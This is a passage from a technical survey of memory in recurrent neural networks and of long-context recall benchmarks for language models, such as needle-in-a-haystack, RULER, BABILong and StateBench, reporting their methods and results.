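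Depth also affects memory. *Depth Enables Long-Term Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ziv, 2019) measures how far a network's output is from treating the two halves of a sequence independently. For an idealised network with one layer of R units, this measure cannot exceed R, however long the sequence is. With two layers, it grows with the length. For 10 units, 10 possible inputs and 20 steps, the limit for one layer is 10, while two layers almost always reach at least 92,378. In Ziv's experiments with orthogonal networks, deeper networks bridged longer delays than shallower ones with the same number of parameters. Because those networks were trained, the experiments alone cannot separate what a shallow network cannot compute from what it failed to learn.

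### Networks whose memory nobody trains

An echo state network leaves out the difficult part of training altogether. Its recurrent weights are random and stay as they are, and only a linear output layer learns. In the version that Jaeger (2012), in *Long Short-Term Memory in Echo State Networks*, tested on the classic synthetic tasks, the state follows

$$h_t = (1-\alpha)\,h_{t-1} + \alpha\,\tanh(W h_{t-1} + W_{in}\,x_t)$$

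where α, the leaking rate, sets how quickly the state changes. Jaeger ran the training sequences through the network, collected the states at the steps where the task requires an answer, and computed the output weights in one go by linear regression. No error signal travels back through time, so no gradient can vanish.

Jaeger set a few global settings by hand, such as network size, α, and the scales of the inputs and recurrent weights. In the "blind" condition, all inputs shared one scale. In the "basic" condition, inputs with different roles had their own scales. In the "smart" condition, Jaeger also built oscillating pairs of units into the network, similar to the rotating pairs in the hand-built solution to copying. Each row of the table covers 100 networks with fresh random weights, and a network counted as a failure if it got more than 1 percent of its test sequences wrong.

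| Task | Length or delay | Units | Condition | Failed networks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 10,000 | 100 | blind | 0 |
| Multiplication | 1,000 | 300 | basic | 0 |
| Temporal order, two symbols | 1,000 | 50 | basic | 0 |
| Temporal order, three symbols | 1,000 | 100 | basic | 0 |
| Recall of the first symbol after random filler | 1,000 | 150 | blind | 0 |
| Copying 5 symbols, alphabet of 2 | 200 | 200 | basic | 13 |
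| Copying 5 symbols, alphabet of 2 | 1,000 | 500 | smart | 0 |
| Copying 10 symbols, alphabet of 5 | 200 | 8,000 | blind | 0 |
| Copying 10 symbols, alphabet of 5 | 300 | 2,000 | smart | 0 |

Three hundred training sequences were enough for the adding task at 10,000 steps, whereas the LSTM of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber needed 853,000 at 1,000 steps. A recurrent network of 100 units can evidently carry the two numbers across at least 5,000 steps, so lack of memory capacity is a poor explanation when a trained network of similar size fails at 200.

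The recall task, which resembles Task 2b (the x and y task with random filler), turned out to be trivial. The best setting had no recurrent connections and a leaking rate of one millionth. Each symbol then adds its own random pattern to the state, and the sum hardly fades over 1,000 steps. With 150 units and 100 symbols, the patterns are linearly independent, so the output layer can detect whether the sum contains the pattern of x or of y. This works because neither symbol occurs in the filler.

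Copying was much harder. The ten symbols carry about 23 bits, yet the blind condition needed 8,000 units for a delay of 200. The network must output the symbols in order and at the right steps, which is difficult for a linear output layer working from a fixed random state. Jaeger stopped at a delay of 300 because of the limited memory and computing time on a notebook computer.

The adding result also shows how fragile stored information can be. The network has to combine each value with its marker, and only the curvature of tanh does this. With inputs scaled to 0.01 and a leaking rate of 0.001, the combined term is on the order of 0.01³ × 0.001, or one billionth. The output layer has to magnify it about a billion times, and the output weights averaged 1.6 billion. Jaeger's software calculated with about 16 digits, but many neural networks use 32-bit numbers, which have about seven. At that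 precision, with states of around 0.01, the rounding errors would be nearly as large as the term itself, and the readout would miss information that the state held.

### Better starting weights

Networks that learn all their weights can still benefit from a good starting point. Orthogonal initialisation starts the recurrent matrix as a random orthogonal matrix, which training can then change. Henaff and colleagues' linear network learned fixed-delay copying when initialised this way, but not when it started from the identity matrix. Since the architecture was the same in both cases, the network could represent a solution, but training from the identity matrix did not find it.

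Orthogonal weights help less when a squashing function such as tanh acts on the state at every step. Carta, Sperduti and Bacciu (2020), in *Short-Term Memory Optimization in Recurrent Neural Networks by Autoencoder-based Initialization*, compared them with initial weights taken from a linear autoencoder, a linear recurrent network fitted by a direct formula so that the whole input sequence can be reconstructed from its final state. They tested both initializations on a tanh network and on a linear memory network, whose recurrent update has no squashing function. All the networks had 128 units.

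| Network | Starting weights | Pixel-by-pixel MNIST | Permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh network | orthogonal | 77.2% | 84.9% |
| Tanh network | autoencoder | 97.0% | 91.8% |
| Linear memory network | orthogonal | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Linear memory network | autoencoder | 98.5% | 96.0% |

Changing the starting weights alone shifted the tanh network's accuracy on the original pixel order by almost 20 percentage points. A benchmark table that listed only the 77.2 percent result would make tanh networks look unable to do the task.

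Gated networks have a simpler adjustment, chrono initialisation, which Tallec and Ollivier introduced in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?* They derive gates from the requirement that a model should cope with sequences stretched or compressed in time. If a sequence runs at half speed, a unit that replaces a share α of its content per step should replace about half as much. If the speed varies, the unit has to compute α afresh at every step, which is what a gate does. The typical forgetting time of such a unit is about 1/α steps.

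The gates of a new LSTM should therefore start with forgetting times that suit the task. With $T_{max}$ as the longest expected gap, the method draws a number u for each cell and sets the biases, the constant terms in the forget gate and the input gate, as follows:

$$u \sim \text{Uniform}(1,\; T_{max}-1), \qquad b_f = \log u, \qquad b_i = -b_f$$

When the other terms in the gate are zero, the logistic sigmoid turns this bias into

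$$f = \sigma(\log u) = \frac{u}{u+1} = 1 - \frac{1}{u+1}$$

A cell with u = 99 keeps 99 percent of its content per step and has a forgetting time of about 100 steps. If $T_{max}$ is 1,000, the slowest possible cell keeps 99.9 percent per step and still has 37 percent of its content after 1,000 steps. The input gate starts at 1/(u+1), so the input and forget gates initially add up to 1. Training can then change their biases independently, as *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) notes. *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) points out that in the GRU the corresponding gates add up to 1 by construction.

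Chrono initialisation greatly improved the LSTM's results on noise-padded CIFAR-10 without changing its architecture or number of weights, so the LSTM's earlier failure there came from training. The method does need an estimate of the gap, $T_{max}$. When Lambrechts and colleagues set $T_{max}$ to 600 on the copy-first-input task, the chrono LSTM matched the best networks at a length of 600 but fell behind them at 50 and 300. A benchmark with a known, fixed gap therefore makes it possible to choose the right setting in advance, which may not be possible with real data.

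### Counting the stable states

Lambrechts and colleagues looked for an internal change in the network when it learns to remember. A network with several attractors, or stable states, can store a fact indefinitely by settling into one or another. If it has only one, every sequence eventually leads to that state and the network forgets everything.

To count the attractors that a network can reach, they run it on a batch of sequences and stop each at a random step. They then feed all the resulting states the same constant input for a long time, usually 2,000 steps, and check which of them end up in the same place. The score, called variability amongst attractors or VAA, is

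$$\text{VAA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\text{number of states that end where state } i \text{ ends}}$$

Each group of states with a common end point contributes 1 to the sum, so the VAA is the number of different end points divided by n. With 200 states, the VAA is 0.005 if there is one attractor, 0.02 if there are four, and 1 if each state has its own.

Most standard networks start with a single attractor. On the copy-first-input task, the ordinary LSTM's VAA never rose and its error never fell, while the chrono LSTM's error fell as its VAA rose. On the denoising benchmark, Lambrechts and colleagues trained three chrono LSTMs that differed only in their random initialization. In one, VAA rose and stayed high, and only that one learned to perform well.

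These observations are correlations, and learning the task could create the attractors. The warmup procedure creates attractors before training begins, to test whether they help the network learn. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent to bring the VAA of each layer close to 0.95. Because a count of end points has no useful gradient, the procedure instead uses a smooth measure of how far apart they lie. It takes only 100 steps and uses the input sequences without their correct answers, so the network cannot learn the task from it.

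After 50 passes through the training data, conventionally initialised networks had an average squared error above 0.5 on the copy-first-input task. Warmed-up LSTMs, GRUs and minimal gated units (a simpler gated design) had errors below 0.001 at lengths of 50, 300 and 600. The attractors evidently help the networks learn.

### The price in precision

Warmup did not help on permuted MNIST, and it made the LSTM and the GRU worse. The conventional networks also did better on the shuffled images padded with 72 black rows. Lambrechts and colleagues explain this as a loss of precision. A network that stores everything in attractors has a limited number of states, whereas combining many small pieces of evidence requires gradual changes that fade over time.

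They therefore split each recurrent layer into two equal halves and warmed up only one of them. The warmed-up half starts with many attractors and can store a result, while the other keeps its ordinary fading dynamics for processing the input. This double-layer network was among the best on all four supervised benchmarks with LSTMs, GRUs and minimal gated units. Its advantage was clearest on the shuffled images with 472 black rows, where the network has to recognise a digit precisely and then hold the answer for a long time.

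### One turn at the end of a corridor

The T-Maze, which Bram Bakker introduced in 2001, tests memory in an agent that chooses its own actions. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, and its first observation indicates whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end. Every later step in the corridor looks the same. At the junction the agent has to turn up or down, and only the first observation indicates which way is correct. The informative segment is a single bit, the corridor is the filler, and the junction is the cue.

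In Lambrechts and colleagues' version, the treasure gives a reward of 4, while a wrong turn or a bump into a wall gives −0.1. An agent that walks straight to the junction and guesses receives 1.95 on average, which is the memoryless baseline. The corridor length L sets the minimum gap, but the actual gap depends on how the agent moves. During random exploration, the agent moves right with probability 1/2 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/6, so it advances a third of a cell per step on average. For a corridor of length 200, its early experience contains gaps of about 600 steps.

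The network has to learn the value of each action from rewards alone. GRU agents that earned more reward also had a higher VAA. At a corridor length of L = 200, every warmed-up network except the chrono LSTM reached the best possible behaviour before any conventional network did. The chrono LSTM was among the slowest with and without warmup. The advantage of warmup grew with the length of the corridor. Chrono initialisation had worked well on the copy-first-input task, so a method that works on one memory task may not work on another.

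### Diagnostics for a benchmark

Four measurements help distinguish the causes of failure. The first is accuracy at each gap, which any test with a random start time provides. The second is the size of the gradient at increasing distances from the answer. The third is how well a new output layer, trained while the rest of the network is frozen, can recover the informative segment from the state just before the cue. The fourth is how well the same architecture performs when trained again from better starting weights.

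| Cause of failure | Accuracy by gap | Gradient at the segment, early in training | New readout on the frozen state | Better starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity or reach | High up to a limit that grows with the network, then a sharp drop | Zero beyond the reach, otherwise any size | Fails beyond the limit | Do not help |
| Training did not find the weights | Near chance except at short gaps, often different from run to run | Close to zero | Fails | Solve the task |
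| Output layer cannot extract the information | Low, even where the state still holds the segment | Any size | Succeeds | Help little |

The new readout should include a nonlinear version, because a linear one can miss information that is there. Carta and colleagues trained three classifiers on the states of the same fixed autoencoder. On MNIST in its original order, a linear classifier reached 86.6 percent, a support vector machine 94.7 percent and a small feedforward network 97.9 percent. The 11-point difference between the linear classifier and the feedforward network comes entirely from the readout. Repeating the test at several steps within the gap shows when the information disappears. In a similar test, Carta and colleagues trained a separate linear readout for each distance up to 300 steps. The LSTM and the orthogonal networks reconstructed past inputs less well than the linear memory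 network that started from the autoencoder.

Gradient size helps show whether a model can be trained to remember, but not how long it could hold information. Carta and colleagues found that the LSTM's gradient vanished within 50 steps, which would leave it with no training signal from most of a 784-step image. An LSTM with suitable gates can still hold information for far longer. The gradient can change during training, so it is worth measuring at the beginning and at the end.

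A successful run from better starting weights proves that the architecture can do the task. A failed run proves little, because the new weights may also have been a poor start. Showing that no weights would work requires an argument about the architecture itself, such as that its window is shorter than the gap or its state has too few bits. Results also vary by chance. Thirteen of Jaeger's 100 networks with the same settings failed at copying five symbols, and two of the three chrono LSTMs failed at denoising. If a training procedure succeeds one time in three, three runs will all fail about 30 percent of the time, and ten runs will all fail less than 2 percent of the time.

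## How are language models tested for recall of a short passage in a long text?

People who test large language models rarely control the training, so they usually cannot retrain a model from better starting weights. The model has already been trained on a large body of text, its developer may keep the weights private, and testers can change only the input text. The tests researchers built under these limits still follow the template of the 1990s.

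In passkey retrieval, the tester hides a random number in a long stretch of repetitive text and asks for it at the end. The needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt introduced in 2023, hides one sentence (the needle) in ordinary prose (the haystack) and ends with a question about it. The needle is the informative segment, the haystack is the filler, and the question is the cue. The scale has grown from gaps of about 1,000 symbols in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's longest tasks to texts of several hundred thousand tokens.

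A plain-language instruction replaces the thousands of training sequences used in earlier tests, so vanishing gradients play no part in the test itself. Most of these models are Transformers whose window covers the whole text, so they only have to find the passage. As in shorter sequences, filler that resembles the passage should make this harder than length alone does.

A model has a 1 in 90,000 chance of guessing a random five-digit number, but it may already know a fact about a real place or person from pretraining. For such facts, the memoryless baseline is the model's score on the same questions without the text.

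### Depth and length

Testers vary the length N of the text and the depth d of the needle, meaning how far into the text it lies, from 0 percent at the start to 100 percent at the end. They usually plot accuracy as a grid, with one cell for each combination. The gap in each cell is approximately

$$\text{gap} = (1-d)\,N$$

| Depth of the needle | Text of 8,000 tokens | Text of 32,000 tokens | Text of 128,000 tokens |
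|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
| 25% | 6,000 | 24,000 | 96,000 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| 75% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same gap occurs at several text lengths, so the grid can separate causes of failure that a single score would mix. A model with a memory span of 20,000 tokens fails wherever the gap is larger than that, which puts its failures in the upper right of the table. It still passes nine of the 15 cells, so it gets partial credit for short gaps, as it would with a random start time. If the amount of filler is the problem, accuracy falls from left to right at every depth. A model that recalls the middle of a text poorly does worst in the central rows, even though the gaps there are shorter than in the top row.

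Tests of language models vary the needle's depth instead of using a random start time, for a somewhat different reason. A pretrained model hasn't practiced on the test's timing unless someone fine-tunes it on such texts, so it can't use the clock shortcut. But it may recall some positions better than others, and a test with the needle always at the start would measure recall only at that position.

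### Recall at the beginning, middle and end

Early long-context models favoured some positions in the input. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested language models on answering questions about a set of documents, only some of which were relevant, and on looking up the value stored under a given key. Accuracy was often highest when the relevant item was at the beginning or end of the input, and it dropped significantly when the item was in the middle. The website LLM Stats summarises later theory that a Transformer's attention favours both ends of the input even before training, when its weights are random.

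*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) tested Falcon Mamba, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on lists of 8 to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Sara". Each list ended with the opening of one of its statements, which the model had to complete. The test used 50 lists for every position, and recall was again U-shaped, with better results for statements near the start and end of the list than for those in the middle. Psychologists call the advantage of early items primacy and that of late items recency. Mamba has no attention, so something else must cause its uneven recall.

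The recency effect occurs because information in the state fades with each update, and late items have gone through fewer updates. When Airlangga and colleagues put random tokens between the list and the query, recall fell at every position, and late items lost much of their advantage.

Primacy is more surprising in a model whose state fades. Mamba processes each number in a token's representation in a separate channel, and every channel has its own small state. Airlangga and colleagues looked for channels that hardly fade. For each component of a channel's state, they multiplied the recurrence factors from the second step to the last:

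$$M = \prod_{t=2}^{T} A_t$$

A component with M = 0.7 still holds 70 percent of what it stored at the first step. A channel counted as long-memory if more than 70 percent of its components had an M of at least 0.7. These channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17.

To test whether the channels matter, they took the three layers with the most long-memory channels and set those channels' recurrence factors to zero at the first statement. Recall of the first statement dropped sharply, but it barely changed when they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen channels. This difference is evidence that the model carries the first item in a small, slowly fading part of its state. The survival of later items is weaker evidence, because an intervention at the start of the list can't harm them much. The zeros in the model's initial state may also help early items, because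 random starting values in one layer improved recall from the middle of the list.

Each word in these lists is a single token, so the longest list has only about 500 tokens. The experiment therefore shows how Mamba divides its memory among nearby items, but not whether the long-memory channels would hold a fact across 100,000 tokens.

In current models, the difficulty of finding facts in the middle of long texts has mostly disappeared. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They called a finding expired when the fitted effect had shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less, and this difficulty was among the 22 expired findings. A finding can expire by this rule even if individual models still show it strongly, so some models may still have this difficulty.

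Parapar (2026), in *Lost in the Evidence?*, found that the choice of topics was a major source of variation in experiments on document order, and that a small set of topics could mask or exaggerate the effect. A grid with only a few texts per cell could likewise produce or hide a U-shaped curve.

### Shared words and conspicuous needles

A perfect score on the simple needle test is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the question often repeats the words of the needle. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), a leaderboard from Stanford University, includes an example in which the model must answer from one of more than 1,000 short documents. The question is in which century important developments in classical music occurred in Normandy. The answer is in a sentence saying that Normandy was the site of important developments in classical music in the 11th century. Apart from "occur",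 every content word of the question is in that sentence, so a model can find the answer by matching words.

The needle may also stand out from its surroundings. A sentence about sandwiches in an essay on software stands out whatever the question is, much as a symbol among blanks does in the copying task. Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications, argues that most long-context tasks require more than this test does, and that high scores on it have given the impression that the problem is largely solved.

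In NoLiMa, a benchmark by Modarressi and colleagues at Adobe Research, the question and the needle share so few words that the model must connect them by meaning, according to LLM Stats. For example, the needle might be "Ines has a flat opposite the Louvre" and the question "Which character has been to Paris?" Searching for "Paris" finds nothing, so the model has to connect the Louvre with Paris while it searches. A recurrent model also has to store Ines and the Louvre without knowing that the question will be about cities.

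Modarressi and colleagues tested twelve leading models, all advertised as handling at least 128,000 tokens. Chroma reports that performance dropped significantly in tests of this kind. Because the needle has not grown longer, the drop must come from the harder search, perhaps together with the extra step of inference. Short texts serve as the control, since a model that connects the Louvre with Paris in a single paragraph but not in a long text has trouble finding the needle.

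### More needles and facts to combine

RULER, a 2024 benchmark, keeps the artificial format but expands the test to 13 tasks, which cover retrieval, following a chain of references, aggregating information from the whole text, and answering questions. Some of the retrieval tasks hide several needles at once.

Mai and Attia also print a question that requires two documents. It asks for the address of the pub whose landlord is Mick Carter, a character in the British soap opera *EastEnders*. Document 170 names the pub, and document 252 gives its address. The question does not name the pub, so the model has to use the first document to identify the second. A model trained on text about *EastEnders* may be able to give the address without either document.

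For the leaderboard, Mai and Attia chose five tasks from three sources and ran eleven models on 100 texts of up to 128,000 words for each task. The table gives the best and worst scores on each task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | What the model has to do | Best score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, one document | Answer from one relevant document among many | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| RULER, several documents | Combine facts from different documents | 0.70 | 0.35 |
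| Novel, multiple choice | Answer a question about the plot | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Novel, summary | Summarise the plot | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| MRCR | Reproduce, for example, the sixth riddle about cars in a long conversation | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The summary score measures how far the wording overlaps with one reference summary, so even a good summary gets a low score. The novels come from ∞Bench, which replaces the main characters' names to make the books harder to recognise, but one example is still plainly Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, with the Ramsays renamed Bronwyn. A model that knows the book could answer from its training, so the 0.97 on plot questions is not purely a measure of reading.

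MRCR is the purest memory test of the five. The conversation contains several requests for a riddle about cars, each followed by a different riddle. The model must reproduce one of these riddles, which is identified only by its place in the order. The score is the similarity between the model's answer and the correct text. Riddles on the same subject share some wording, so a wrong riddle can still earn a partial score, and a score of 0.26 need not mean that a quarter of the answers were right.

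GPT-4.1 had the best average, 0.588. The models ranked in nearly the same order on a general capability leaderboard (rank correlation 0.90), so the five tasks probably measure general ability in part.

### Facts hidden in books

*In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) combines the needle test with an older set of reasoning puzzles. Its benchmark, BABILong, scatters short statements about people and objects among sentences from books. One puzzle contains the statements "Mary got the milk there" and "Mary travelled to the hallway", and the question is where the milk is. The answer depends on both statements and their order. Each puzzle also includes irrelevant statements in the same style as distractors, with up to 320 statements in all. Testers can make the book text as long as they like.

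GPT-4 Turbo, with a window of 128,000 tokens, solved three of the first five kinds of puzzle almost perfectly without book text. Its accuracy fell on all five as the text grew to fill the window. Each cell in the results is an average over 25 texts, so its standard error can reach 10 percentage points. Small differences between neighbouring cells therefore mean little, but the decline across the whole range is clear.

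Placing a search program in front of the model did not solve the problem. The program gives the model only the passages most similar to the question. For the milk puzzle, it may find the statement about the milk, but it misses the one about Mary's trip to the hallway, which has too little in common with the question.

### Models that must store the passage

Kuratov and colleagues then tried a much smaller model, GPT-2, with a recurrent memory. The model reads 512 tokens at a time and passes 16 memory vectors from each segment to the next. It can access earlier segments only through those vectors, so it has to store the facts instead of finding them later. Training started with texts of one segment and gradually lengthened them to 32 segments, about 16,000 tokens.

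The model's accuracy fell only slightly between that length and 128,000 tokens. A variant that keeps all its old memory vectors and searches them did better, and both versions beat GPT-4 with a search program at 10 million tokens, more than 600 times the training length. Kuratov and colleagues also inspected the memory on an easy puzzle and found that it hardly changed while the model read book text but changed visibly when a relevant statement appeared. Mamba's gates have to behave the same way in selective copying.

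The comparison with GPT-4 favours the small model in one respect. Kuratov and colleagues trained a separate copy on 10,000 examples of each puzzle, so it could learn what kind of statement to store and what kind of question would follow. GPT-4 Turbo had only a written instruction. Training on the task helps large models too. GPT-3.5 improved on 16,000-token texts after training on only 100 examples of the simplest puzzle.

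A general-purpose language model with a fixed-size state doesn't have this advance notice. When the question comes at the end of a text containing more than 1,000 documents, any of them might matter, and the state cannot hold them all. In *Scaling up the State Size of RNN LLMs for Long-Context Scenarios*, Liu, Gao and Chen identify state size as a critical bottleneck for recurrent language models. Even at a context of 2,000 tokens, the state is much smaller than what a Transformer stores. This fits the poor recall of the recurrent model Hawk in von Oswald and colleagues' window sweep.

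A recurrent model has to store different information depending on whether the question comes before or after the text. If the question comes first, the model can ignore everything irrelevant to it, and its state needs room for only one fact. Testing both orders would show whether a model fails because its state is too small or because it loses the fact over the gap. A Transformer can reread the text in light of the question in either order.

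### Which tests are saturated

The standard recall tests no longer separate the leading models. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on texts of 512,000 tokens. All five came close to the maximum score on a selection of recall tasks from RULER and HELMET, another benchmark for long texts. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored above 90 percent at 128,000 tokens. A year earlier, the best model on the Stanford leaderboard had scored 0.88 and 0.70 on two of RULER's question-answering tasks, with much shorter texts. The two sets of scores come from different selections of tasks, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest that models have improved.

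The same models did badly when the answer was not written anywhere in the text. In one of the LEAPS tasks, the text describes a long series of swaps between cups, some with a ball underneath, and the model has to work out where the balls end up. On this task and two similar ones, about piles of coins and orders in a market, the five models often did no better than a naive strategy such as guessing, and sometimes did worse. The model only has to remember a small amount at any moment, and that amount doesn't grow with the text. But one missed swap can make the final answer wrong, so nearly every step is informative and the task is dense, like permuted MNIST.

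Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve these tasks by writing code. A model allowed to run a program could follow the cups exactly, so the low scores reflect what the models can do by reading and reasoning. Some models tried to write out every swap and reached their output limit. Raising the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens helped somewhat, but raising it again to 32,000 did not help further.

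### Following facts that change

The Allen Institute for AI released the benchmark *StateBench* in November 2026. It measures how hard it is to follow changing facts. If John gives Mary the knife in a detective story, the reader has to remember that Mary now has it. The accompanying paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), distinguishes four levels of difficulty and explains them with variables in a computer program.

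| Level | Typical update | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | x = 4, never changed | Find any assignment to x |
| Aperiodic | x = 2, replacing the old value | Find the latest assignment to x |
| Soluble | x = x + 5 | Find the latest replacement and add every later increase |
| General finite | x and y swap values | Trace the value back through every swap |

The easiest level is the needle test with many copies of the needle. At the aperiodic level, the model has to pick the most recent value of x, and the older values are distractors. The two harder levels can't be solved by finding a single statement.

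The benchmark derives all four versions of a problem from one sequence of updates. The versions have the same number of variables, with updates in the same places, so a difference in results between them comes from the kind of update, not the length of the problem. The problems have between 8 and 64,000 updates.

Four commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder ones, they fell to chance level somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Flash is the faster and cheaper line of Gemini models, so a larger Gemini might stay above chance at longer lengths. Even so, these models failed at lengths far below the 512,000 tokens at which the leading models pass recall tests.

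Recurrent models have the advantage here. The paper also reports results for small models, with 275 million parameters each, trained directly on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested on up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design with a fixed-size state, handled the longer sequences with no loss of accuracy on the three easier levels. The Transformers learned the two easiest levels at the training lengths but failed on longer sequences, lasting at best to about ten times the training length. They did not fully learn the general level even at the training lengths. The current values of a few variables fit easily into a small state, and a recurrent model can revise them as each update arrives. A Transformer has every update available but must work out their combined effect when it reaches the question.

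That advantage did not carry over to models trained on ordinary text. A 7-billion-parameter Transformer and a hybrid of the same size, which combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, scored only about 90 percent on the aperiodic level. On the general level, both scored at chance at every length. The hybrid has a component that can solve these problems, but pretraining on ordinary text did not train it to do so.

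Models also scored much higher when a sequence was worded like a RULER task than when the same updates described the cells of a spreadsheet. On the easiest level, small models scored almost perfectly in the RULER format and near chance in the spreadsheet format. RULER has been public since 2024, so familiarity with its style may explain part of the gap, and a high score in that format may overstate how well a model would recall the same facts from a real document.
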